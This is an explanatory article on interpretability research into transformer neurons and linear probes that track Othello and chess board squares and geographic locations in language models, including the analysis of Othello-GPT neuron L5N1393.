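# Neurons that track board squares and map locations in transformers

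## The models, their tasks and what it means for a neuron to be selective for position

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text or moves in a game, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A large share of its parameters belongs to simple units called neurons. In transformers trained on games of Othello or chess, certain neurons become active when a particular square, or a short line of squares, is in a particular state. In some language models, the activity of certain neurons varies with the geographic location of a city named in the text. These neurons are position-selective, where "position" means a place on a board or a map, not a place in the token sequence.

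Researchers have also used a simple readout of hundreds of activations at once to recover a whole Othello board, or a rough map of the world, from a model that received only moves or text. It isn't clear how the single neurons relate to this wider pattern. They might produce it, take input from it, or have little to do with it. Board games are useful for studying this question because the exact state of the board is always known.

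### Othello and its hidden board

Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc. Opposing discs are trapped when they form an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The mover then turns over every trapped disc. A player without a legal move passes, and when neither side can move, the player with more discs wins.

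The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* shows how discs change colour. Letters A to H mark the columns from the left, and numbers 1 to 8 mark the rows from the top. The game starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on E4 and D5, the four centre squares. Black moves first and plays C4. The white disc on D4 is now between black discs on C4 and E4, so it turns black. White replies on C3. The disc on D4 is now diagonally between white discs on C3 and E5, so it turns white again.

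Now Black can play C2, because it has a white disc directly below it on C3 and a black disc below that on C4. Black can't play B2, because the three white discs on the diagonal from it lead to an empty square, F6, instead of a black disc. The line that makes C2 legal is a board pattern: an empty square, then a straight run of their discs, then one of mine, where "mine" and "theirs" are from the point of view of the player to move.

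The written record of this game is "C4, C3". D4 has changed colour twice, but it never appears in an Othello record because it is full from the start. Discs never leave the board, so the occupied squares are easy to work out. They are the four in the centre and every square in the record. Colour is harder to work out because it depends on every flip so far, and each flip depends on the colours at the time.

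A person would replay the game on a board and update it after each move, but a transformer has no such loop. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, point out that updating move by move would take as many layers as the longest game has moves, which is 60. The network they studied has eight layers, so it has to work out the board after every move in parallel, starting each time from the raw list of moves.

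### Three kinds of model

That network is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and represents each move with a vector of 512 numbers, which is updated from layer to layer. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a vocabulary of 61 tokens, one for each of the 60 playable squares and one for a pass. The input does not specify that the tokens form a grid or that moves flip discs.

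Since the training games follow no strategy, the best possible prediction spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves. Othello-GPT comes close. Its top choice is illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. Li and colleagues also checked whether it had memorised games. They removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new model on the rest. It still erred only 0.02% of the time on games it could not have seen. A version trained on about 112,000 human championship games did much worse, at 5.17%, and almost all the work on Othello neurons concerns the random-move model. (That work usually labels squares the other way round, with the letter for the row, and Nanda numbers the columns from 0, so labels such as C0 occur.)

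Chess transformers come in two designs, and what a selective neuron would mean depends a good deal on the design. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, kept close to the Othello setup. The models read the ordinary text record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time and predict the next character. As in Othello, they are not shown the board, but the moves determine it exactly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses this property to test how well sequence models track a changing state. The notation "Nf3" gives the square a knight moves to but not the square it came from. On the other hand, chess pieces never change colour, and for that reason Nanda considers the chess board far easier to reconstruct than the Othello board.

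The other design gives the model the board directly as input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This transformer has one token for each of the 64 squares, and information can flow between any two squares in both directions. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use the same layout in *Chessformer*. Each of their tokens starts from a list of twelve numbers that marks which piece, if any, is on the square, along with the same kind of list for earlier positions in the game. They argue that this layout lets researchers attribute activations directly to squares.

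Giving each square its own token also changes what it means for a neuron to be selective for position. In Othello-GPT, a neuron computes one value per move, and any information about location has to be in that value. In a one-token-per-square model, each neuron computes 64 values per board, one at each square, using the same weights. If its value at the C4 token reflects what stands on C4, that is unsurprising, because the input at that token already contains this information. A neuron in such a model could detect a pinned piece anywhere on the board without being selective for any square.

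Language models given place names are the third case. A researcher feeds in a name such as "Lagos", perhaps within a short sentence, and records the model's internal activity at the end of the name. The input contains no coordinates, so any information the model has about location must come from its training text. Latitude and longitude are continuous, while an Othello square has one of three states. A city's location is also fixed, so the model has to retrieve it, while Othello-GPT has to compute a board that changes with every move. There is no strong reason to expect the two tasks to produce the same kind of neuron.

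### Neurons, the residual stream, probes and superposition

The running vector of 512 numbers in Othello-GPT is the residual stream. Every transformer has one at each token, though the width varies. It begins as a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer then adds to it in two steps. Call the vector x:

x′ = x + (outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

Attention heads bring in information from other tokens. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, contains the neurons and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. The components only add to the stream, so its final value is the sum of their contributions. Researchers can therefore trace any linear measurement of the stream back to individual heads and neurons.

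An MLP neuron has a vector of input weights u, a bias b (a single number) and a vector of output weights v. Its activation is

a = f(u · x′ + b)

and it adds the vector a·v to the stream. The dot product u · x′ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. (The formula ignores a rescaling step that GPT-style models apply first.) The function f is the nonlinearity. Othello-GPT uses a smooth curve known as GELU, which stays near zero for clearly negative inputs and roughly equals the input for clearly positive ones.

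The nonlinearity f lets a neuron act as a logical AND. Suppose the stream contains three perpendicular directions, for "C2 is empty", "C3 is theirs" and "C4 is mine", and that the coordinate along each is 1 when the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that a neuron has an input weight of 1 on each direction and a bias of −2.5. When all three statements are true, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron is active. When only two are true, the sum is −0.5, and a nonlinearity that cuts negative values to zero makes the neuron inactive. The neuron therefore detects the board pattern that made C2 legal in the sample game, and if v points the right way, its output raises the score of C2 as the next move. Without f, the output would only be lower with two true statements than with three.

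Researchers usually test whether the stream contains a direction for "C3 is theirs" with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained on activations recorded from the finished model. For one Othello square, the probe consists of three vectors, one each for mine, theirs and empty. It takes the dot product of each with x and converts the three scores into probabilities. For a map, the probe predicts latitude as w · x + c, where w is a learned vector and c is a constant. Researchers deliberately keep probes this simple because a more powerful probe might extract the moves from the activations and work out the board by itself, and then its success would show little about the model.

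The choice of labels can decide whether a probe works. Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty and got poor results from linear probes, while Nanda and colleagues used "mine", "theirs" or empty and recovered the board almost perfectly. The sample game shows how these labels differ. D4 went from white to black and back to white, but its label was "theirs" all three times because it always held a disc of the opponent of the player to move. The disc on E5 was never flipped, yet its label went from "theirs" to "mine" to "theirs" as the turn changed.

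A successful probe's vectors are directions in the same 512-dimensional space as the neurons' weights. A high cosine similarity between the probe's direction for a square and a neuron's u suggests that the neuron reads that square, and a high similarity with its v suggests that the neuron helps to write it. If many neurons contribute to a direction, the information along it is a distributed representation, but the probe alone doesn't show how many neurons contribute.

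A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. For example, only two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but three fit at 120 degrees to one another. Each then interferes somewhat with the other two, which is tolerable if the features are rarely present together. Nanda distinguishes superposition in the residual stream from superposition among the neurons of a layer. Nanda thinks the first kind is very likely in Othello-GPT because the board alone would take up about 128 of the stream's 512 dimensions, at two per square, and 16,384 neurons all write into the same space, although many of them could be redundant. Superposition among neurons produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

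There is some reason to expect a single neuron to be meaningful, because f acts on each neuron separately. A researcher could rotate the axes of the residual stream, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged (apart from that rescaling step), so no single coordinate of the stream is special. But rotating the neurons of a layer would change what the layer computes. This makes useful features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

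### Four questions about a selective neuron

A neuron's activation may rise when C3 holds one of the opponent's discs. Whether the neuron "represents" that square is several questions, which neuroscientists have had longer to separate. The vocabulary comes from research on place cells, neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported them in 1971. Later experiments showed that the animal's location can be inferred from the combined activity of many such cells, and that stimulating some of them makes a rat behave as though it were somewhere else.

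Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence in this field under four headings. Sensitivity means that the response carries information about the feature. Specificity is how much of the variation in the response comes from that feature alone. Invariance means that the response stays the same when other things change. Functionality means that something downstream uses the information.

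Sensitivity and specificity are both calculated from the mutual information I between feature and response, which measures how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity divides I by the total uncertainty of the feature, and specificity divides it by the total uncertainty of the response. A neuron that is active exactly when C3 is theirs is perfectly specific to that square, because the state of C3 accounts for all of the neuron's variation. Its sensitivity to the whole board is tiny, because it carries next to no information about most of the other 63 squares. The full residual stream is highly sensitive to the board, since a probe can recover every square from it, but much less specific, since it also varies for many other reasons. A successful probe shows sensitivity and a sharply tuned neuron shows specificity, so the two results don't conflict.

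Correlation, the most familiar measure, is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish sensitivity from specificity. It can also miss a relationship. A neuron that responded to places near the equator and stopped responding towards both poles could have zero correlation with latitude while carrying plenty of information about it.

Precision and recall work better for the yes-or-no facts of a board game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) treats a neuron as a detector for a board pattern, counting it as "on" whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of boards containing the pattern that turn the neuron on, and precision is the share of boards turning the neuron on that contain the pattern. If 1,000 of 10,000 boards contain the pattern, a neuron that is on for 500 of those and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A neuron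 that is on for 4,000 boards, including all 1,000 with the pattern, has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67 for the first neuron and 0.4 for the second. Roughly, recall measures whether the neuron responds to its target and precision measures whether it responds to anything else, though neither is the same as the information measures of Pohl and colleagues.

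Prediction can also run the other way, from the board to the neuron. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits a short decision tree that predicts each neuron's activation from the state of the squares and the latest move. R² is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the tree accounts for, so it measures specificity. A low R² is hard to interpret, because the neuron may follow a rule too long for the tree.

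None of these scores establishes invariance. Lin and colleagues found neurons in Othello-GPT that respond mainly to the move number. Corners are impossible to reach in the first few moves and tend to fill late, so a neuron that is active late in the game will correlate with full corners. Comparing boards at the same move number, with the corner full and with it empty, can reveal this. The problem is worse for geography. A neuron that responds to French-sounding names will seem to track longitude within Europe, and only a test on places whose names don't match their location, such as French-named towns in Louisiana, would expose it.

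Observation alone can't show whether the model uses a neuron. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers fix the neuron's activation at zero, or at its average, and measure how the predictions change. If the neuron detects the pattern that makes C2 legal, removing it should lower the probability of C2 on boards with that pattern. It should have much less effect on boards where C2 is legal through some other line, and Singh and colleagues use this kind of comparison as their control. However, ablation can have little effect even when the model regularly uses the neuron, because other parts of the network can compensate. Othello-GPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random activations and so encourages redundancy. Nanda saw signs of such redundancy, with a later layer compensating for a part that had been altered.

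A network can have both "one neuron per place" and "a direction shared by many neurons". The imagined C2 neuron is sharply selective for three squares, but it reads their states from directions that many other neurons may have helped to write. How far do real networks rely on selective neurons that read and write a shared board or map, and how far do they keep a separate neuron for each place?

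## Linear probes: boards and maps stored across many neurons

The study of Othello-GPT began with probes, and the first linear ones had high error rates. Li and colleagues recorded the residual stream after each of the eight layers and trained classifiers to label every square as black, white or empty. They trained the probes on 80% of the recorded positions and tested them on the rest. About 53% of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong 20.4% to 23.1% of the time, depending on the layer.

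The same probes on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, had errors between 26.7% and 28.9%, which makes the trained result look weak. Random weights scramble the list of moves without erasing it, and the list is enough to work out which squares are full. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the disc colour on the other 47% at random would be wrong on about 23.5% of all squares. So the linear probes had probably located the discs but learned very little about their colour.

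Li and colleagues then added a hidden layer to the probe. Its error fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. The moves were available in the untrained network too, so the control suggests that the probe wasn't just reconstructing the board from the moves. They concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form. This would have been hard to reconcile with any account based on single neurons, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of the stream and can detect a disc's colour directly only if colour lies along some direction.

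Nanda found the solution while looking at neurons. Some were active only on odd moves in one game and only on even moves in another. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another on odd moves, and to the reverse on even moves. The two descriptions are the same if the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A linear colour probe trained only on odd moves was almost perfect, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once Nanda reversed its output.

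With mine/theirs labels, Nanda and colleagues reached up to 99.6% accuracy, against about 75% for a linear probe with colour labels. The best linear result in the original study was nearer 80%. Both linear results with colour labels are close to the 76% expected from a probe that finds the empty squares and guesses the rest. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got nearly the same results from a network they trained themselves. Their colour probes stayed at about 75% in every layer, while their mine/theirs probes rose from 90.8% after the first layer to over 98% after the fourth and levelled off at 99.5% from the sixth.

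### Why colour labels defeat a linear probe

Two short games show the problem. In the sample game from the previous section, Black plays C4 and White replies C3, and the disc on E5 stays white throughout. In another game, Black opens with E6, which flips the disc on E5 to black, and White replies F4, which flips E4 but leaves E5 black. Suppose the stream has one coordinate m for E5, equal to +1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

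| Moves so far | Player to move | Disc on E5 | Label | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | White | white | mine | +1 |
| C4, C3 | Black | white | theirs | −1 |
| E6 | White | black | theirs | −1 |
| E6, F4 | Black | black | mine | +1 |

A linear colour probe computes w·m + c and outputs "white" when the result is positive. But m is +1 both after C4, when the disc is white, and after E6 and F4, when it is black. The probe must give the same output in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

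It doesn't help to tell the probe whose turn it is. Let t be +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is, and let the probe compute w·m + v·t + c. The two positions with a white disc require

w + v + c > 0 and −w − v + c > 0,

and adding these gives c > 0. The two positions with a black disc require

−w + v + c < 0 and w − v + c < 0,

and adding these gives c < 0. No choice of weights works. Multiplication does work, since m·t is +1 whenever the disc is white and −1 whenever it is black, and a hidden layer can approximate a product. Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probes had learned something equivalent, an exclusive-or of "I am playing white" and "this disc is mine".

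A linear probe can therefore fail because of the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical network that calculates gravitational force and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents the squared distance linearly, but not the distance itself. The square is the more natural quantity here because it appears in Newton's law.

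The network also represents other facts about the game as directions in its activations. A probe that only separates empty squares from full ones is 98.9% accurate before the first layer's neurons act, because the first attention heads already copy in the list of played moves. Nanda and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether the latest move had flipped a disc, which reached an F1 score of 0.97. They hadn't expected this, since the network doesn't update the board move by move.

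### Changing the board by adding a vector

To check whether the network uses the board that a probe reads, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then see whether the predicted moves change to match. In the sample game after C4 and C3, Black can play C2 because C3 is "theirs" and C4 is "mine". If an edit turns C3 into "mine", Black has nothing to trap on that line, and C2 should drop out of the predictions.

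Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe. They held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector x by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board, and α is the step size. To score an edit, they took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing because the network can't have memorised moves for boards that never occur.

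Linear directions made the procedure much simpler. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a multiple of the probe's vector for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as gradient descent had done. Erasing a disc cut them from 2.73 to 0.02. Subtracting the "just flipped" direction had a weaker effect, cutting errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

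The edits usually have to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, but the probe read the original disc again at the next. The change held only after they repeated the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have left information in the residual stream that the edit doesn't touch, or that later components may compensate for the change.

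Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, which better shows where the network uses the board. Edits in the middle layers clearly changed the predicted moves, especially early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, even though probes are most accurate there. Presumably the network no longer uses the board by that point, but the information remains in the residual stream. They also trained a single-layer network, which played legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered its board about as accurately as after the first layer of the deeper networks, but editing that board didn't change the moves as it should have. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved like the full-sized one.

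Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's own output gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the board filled up. It still happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Near the end most empty squares are legal anyway, so a simpler rule may often be enough. Yet edits across the layers still worked in this part of the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to find a legal move, and that only one of them uses the full board.

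### One copy of the board, and what its squares share

Successful edits don't rule out a second copy of the board along other directions in the network. The probe has three vectors for each square, but only the differences between them affect its answer, so it uses two directions per square. To test for a second copy, Singh and colleagues removed those two directions from the activations at the end of layer 5 (counting from 0) and trained a new probe on the same 50,000 games. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they conclude that the representation is unique.

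The 33% figure is oddly low, since always answering "empty" should score about 53% and a retrained probe ought to do at least that well. Perhaps the score weights the three states equally, in which case guessing would get a third. Nanda and colleagues report a similarly low 34% to 37% for a linear probe on an untrained network. Either way, the drop is large, and a second linear copy at that layer would have prevented it. The test can't exclude a nonlinear copy, or one at a different layer. But if there is only one copy, all neurons that take the state of C3 from this point in the stream must take it through the same two directions, even if they use it differently.

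A standard probe treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have common parts. Their probe has a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three states, and the same three state vectors serve the whole board. In a tensor product representation, an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the board is then a sum of 64 small matrices:

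B = r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + … + r₆₄f₆₄ᵀ

where each f is the vector for whatever that square currently holds. The probe learns a linear map from the stream to B, and it scores the statement "square s is in state c" as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 numbers per square vector and two per state vector, this probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. B contains 104 numbers (52 × 2), fewer than the 128 implied by Nanda's estimate of two dimensions per square, so the squares must share some dimensions. Swapping one state vector for another inside B changed the predicted moves with almost no errors, including when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once.

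The square vectors also roughly reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the other squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were actual neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounted for 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. When they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24%, so part of the pattern comes from the statistics of Othello positions rather than from the network.

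It is less clear that the factored form is better than a plain linear probe of the same size. Lee and colleagues cut the ordinary probe down to the same number of parameters, and its accuracy dropped to 85%. However, they cut it down after training, while the factored probe could adapt to its limits during training, so the comparison favours the factored probe. They also say they don't claim that the network itself computes tensor products or keeps separate spaces for squares and states. Each vector of the ordinary probe can be nearly rebuilt from the factored one, and the structure may just be a compact way for a researcher to write the directions down.

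The results so far come from one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which is a different measurement from the 99% accuracy of supervised probes. They also found that the models learned very similar board features. These results make it less likely that the board representation is a quirk of Othello-GPT.

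### A map of the world in Llama-2

For geography the labels are continuous, so researchers use regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places worldwide, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The places included cities, lakes and buildings. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 models and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token.

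Call the recorded activations A, with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes Y. Ridge regression finds the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution is

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because the largest model has 8,192 numbers per place, which makes it easy for a probe to memorise its training examples.

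The table below shows the results for Llama-2-70B, the largest model. The last two columns give the proximity error, which is the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location is. A perfect score is 0, and random predictions would score 0.5. A block is a country on the world map, a state on the US map and a borough on the New York map.

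| Places | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Proximity error | Proximity error with the whole block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| USA | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improves its accuracy on the maps and lowers it for New York, whereas in Othello it had turned a poor colour probe into a good one. Accuracy rises through the first half of the model's layers and then levels off. It also rises with model size, from an R² of 0.881 on the world map for the 7-billion-parameter version to 0.911 for the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark got about the same results when the prompt asked for the latitude and longitude as when it contained only the name, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than they had expected.

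### Coordinates or countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise a serious objection. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate direction for each country, with a value of 1 for places in that country and 0 for the rest. A probe can give the French direction a weight of 46, roughly the latitude of the middle of France, and the Japanese direction a weight of 36. It would then predict about the right latitude for any town in either country. R² would be high because most countries are small compared with the distances between them, but all of the geometry would be in the probe's weights, which were fitted to the labels.

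Leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data partly separates the two possibilities. If the stream contained only country membership, the probe would have no basis for weighting the missing country or placing its towns. The average proximity error on the world map more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below 0.5. In the plotted predictions, the probe usually placed the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model has spatial coordinates of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

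It is weak because membership features needn't follow national borders. The stream could contain directions for "in South America" or "Spanish-speaking", and these would put Peru somewhere near its neighbours even if the probe had never seen a Peruvian town. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of such features would fit their results. The New York figures are worse for the idea of a map. When a borough is left out, the error is 0.433, which is close to chance, so whatever the probe learned about the other boroughs hardly transferred.

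The probe might also be adding up separate latitude directions for cities, lakes and buildings. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of place at a time, the error on the world map rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the types seem to share most of their directions. None of these tests show that the model uses the map, so Gurnee and Tegmark went on to look for space neurons.

Latitude and longitude may not be the best labels either. Two islands on either side of the 180° meridian can be close neighbours with longitudes almost 360° apart, and a linear probe for longitude will get at least one of them badly wrong. A forum post titled *There is a globe in your LLM* avoids this by predicting x, y and z coordinates in three-dimensional space. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average straight-line distance through the Earth between the predicted and true points was 535 miles, about the distance from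 Paris to Berlin. But the author first removed some 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model failed to identify their country. The model could therefore identify the country of every remaining place, and a country-membership probe does well under that condition.

One reply to *There is a globe in your LLM* points out that much simpler models can yield similar maps, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together in text. A table of word co-occurrences would therefore be a stronger baseline for a geographic probe than an untrained network. A language model's map is surprising only to the extent that it is more accurate than a map derived from such a table.

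### Streets and neighbourhoods in 2026

A transformer trained on taxi routes is a cleaner case because its training data contain no place names or prose. It receives an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW" from random walks through Manhattan, and predicts the next turn. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a version with 48 layers and a stream of 1,600 numbers. For each of 4,516 intersections, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection.

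They then fitted a ridge regression from these directions to latitude and longitude on 80% of the intersections and tested it on the rest. R² was 0.988 for both coordinates. With random weights in the same architecture, it was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. So the probe can explain about half of the variance without any training of the network, presumably because nearby intersections appear with similar turns and destinations, and training supplies most of the rest. However, the test intersections were scattered at random among the training ones, and most would have had close neighbours in the training set, which makes this a much easier test than leaving out a country.

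Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network arranges its intersections more by their legal turns than by their location. When they grouped the intersections' directions by similarity, the groups matched the sets of legal turns much better than areas of the map (0.574 against 0.192, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). Two distant corners with the same exits can have very similar directions. Coordinates can evidently be read almost perfectly from a code that mainly serves another purpose, which is a reason for caution about the R² of 0.911 for Llama-2 as well.

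The network does use the intersection directions. Beckmann and colleagues started with a taxi one turn from its goal, subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another intersection, also one turn from the goal but requiring a different turn. The network then output the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8% with randomly chosen intersections. When they used the vectors of a trained linear probe instead of these averaged directions, the success rate was at most 59%. The best vectors for reading a location from the network are apparently not the best for changing it, which matters when comparing a neuron's output weights with a probe. Their evidence that the network uses spatial information comes from a separate pair of directions, which encode the bearing from the taxi to its goal. Setting this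 bearing by hand made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18°. They didn't show that the network uses latitude and longitude as such.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, probed models at the scale of neighbourhoods. They used three open models with 9 to 20 billion parameters and location descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "three blocks from the nearest beach". Without further training, the models had little information about either city. When given a location's coordinates, two of the three produced worse descriptions than ones drawn at random from the training set. This is consistent with Llama-2's poor results on New York.

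After Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to describe locations, probes recovered the coordinates behind a description more accurately. The probes' error mostly decreased towards the last layers, whereas Llama-2's world map had stopped improving about halfway through. In many of the comparisons, models that received each location as a continuous vector did as well as or better than models that received the coordinates as text, although only the text models had seen the digits next to the descriptions.

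These probes have a hidden layer, so they don't show that the coordinates lie along directions. Chu and colleagues also chose the probes' training and test descriptions at random from the set they had used for fine-tuning. Phrases like "close to the beach" can therefore appear in both, and a probe can place them fairly well by memorizing where the beach is.

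## Reading one Othello neuron from its weights and strongest activations

A successful probe shows that the residual stream contains the board state, but not which parts of the network use it. One part that does is neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393, counting from 0). This neuron seemed to swap colours, which led Nanda to the mine/theirs labels. The directions of the probe trained with those labels then made it possible to interpret the neuron's weights.

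L5N1393 appears to detect a board pattern in which C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Here letters mark rows and columns are numbered from 0, so the three squares run diagonally down and to the right from the left edge of the board (A3, B4 and C5 in official notation). In this pattern, the player to move can play C0 and flip the disc on D1. The neuron therefore detects one of the possible reasons why C0 is legal, rather than the state of a single square.

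### How the neuron came to light

Nanda found L5N1393 by activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another. The first run used the opening 30 moves of an arbitrary game, and the second changed only the last move, from H0 to G0. C0 was legal after the first sequence but not after the second. The likely reason is that an opponent's disc on G0 can flip the disc on E2, which lies on the same diagonal as G0 and F1, while a disc on H0 can't.

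The network gave C0 a high score in the first run and a low score in the second. Nanda copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much this closed the gap between the two scores. The MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. Trying all 16,384 neurons one at a time would have been slow, so Nanda tried only those whose activations differed most between the two runs. Copying L5N1393 alone closed 75% of the gap.

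Copying in the other direction, from the second run into the first, had much less effect. L5N1393 was thus enough to restore most of C0's score, but neither it nor any other neuron Nanda tried was necessary, perhaps because dropout encourages redundancy. The 75% was well above the neuron's direct contribution to the score, since part of its effect passed through later neurons. Restoring L5N1393 changed some neurons in layer 6 and weakened a strong negative contribution from layer 7. These results come from one pair of move sequences, so the 75% may not be typical.

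### Averaging the boards with the strongest activations

To find out what L5N1393 responded to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and kept the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Nanda then averaged the boards at those positions, coding each square as +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty.

When discs are labelled by colour, averaging the boards can hide a consistent pattern. Suppose 15 of the 30 boards have a black disc on D1 and a white one on E2, and the other 15 have the reverse. Both squares average 0, just as they would if they were always empty. Nanda noticed both arrangements among the strongest examples and saw that the neuron was active on alternate moves within a game. Multiplying every second board by −1 turns black and white into mine and theirs. After this step, D1 was theirs and E2 was mine on all 30 boards.

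Thirty boards are enough for a result this clean. If D1 were equally likely to be mine or theirs, it would be theirs on all 30 of a set of independent boards about once in a billion times. The boards aren't fully independent, since several may come from one game, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. Nanda also found a few other neurons whose averages were clear when pieces were labelled mine/theirs but not when they were labelled by colour.

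An average near 0 is still ambiguous after the sign change, because the square may always be empty or may be mine and theirs equally often. Nanda therefore also calculated how often each square was occupied. The method's use of only the top 1% of activations is a more serious limitation. If a neuron responds strongly to one pattern and moderately to three others, the strongest examples will show only the first, and the neuron will look more specific than it is.

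### Projecting the weights onto the probe's directions

Weights don't depend on a choice of example games, so they provide a partly separate check. Nanda combined the probe's three vectors for each square into two:

ownership = mine − theirs

emptiness = empty − ½ · mine − ½ · theirs

The procedure scales each of these directions to length 1 and takes its cosine similarity with the neuron's input weights u. The 64 ownership cosines can be drawn as one board and the 64 emptiness cosines as another. A strongly positive value on the ownership board means a disc of mine on that square raises the neuron's input, and a strongly negative value means a disc of theirs does. For L5N1393, the weights mostly matched C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine. This agrees with the averaged boards and adds the condition that C0 is empty, which the ownership average couldn't establish.

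The method also works on a network that someone else trained. Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 0*, trained a smaller transformer on two million random 6×6 Othello games. In layer 5, the input weights of neuron 415 matched F2 empty, F3 theirs and F4 mine, and its output weights raised the score of F2. L5N1393 has the same kind of pattern, but along a diagonal instead of an edge.

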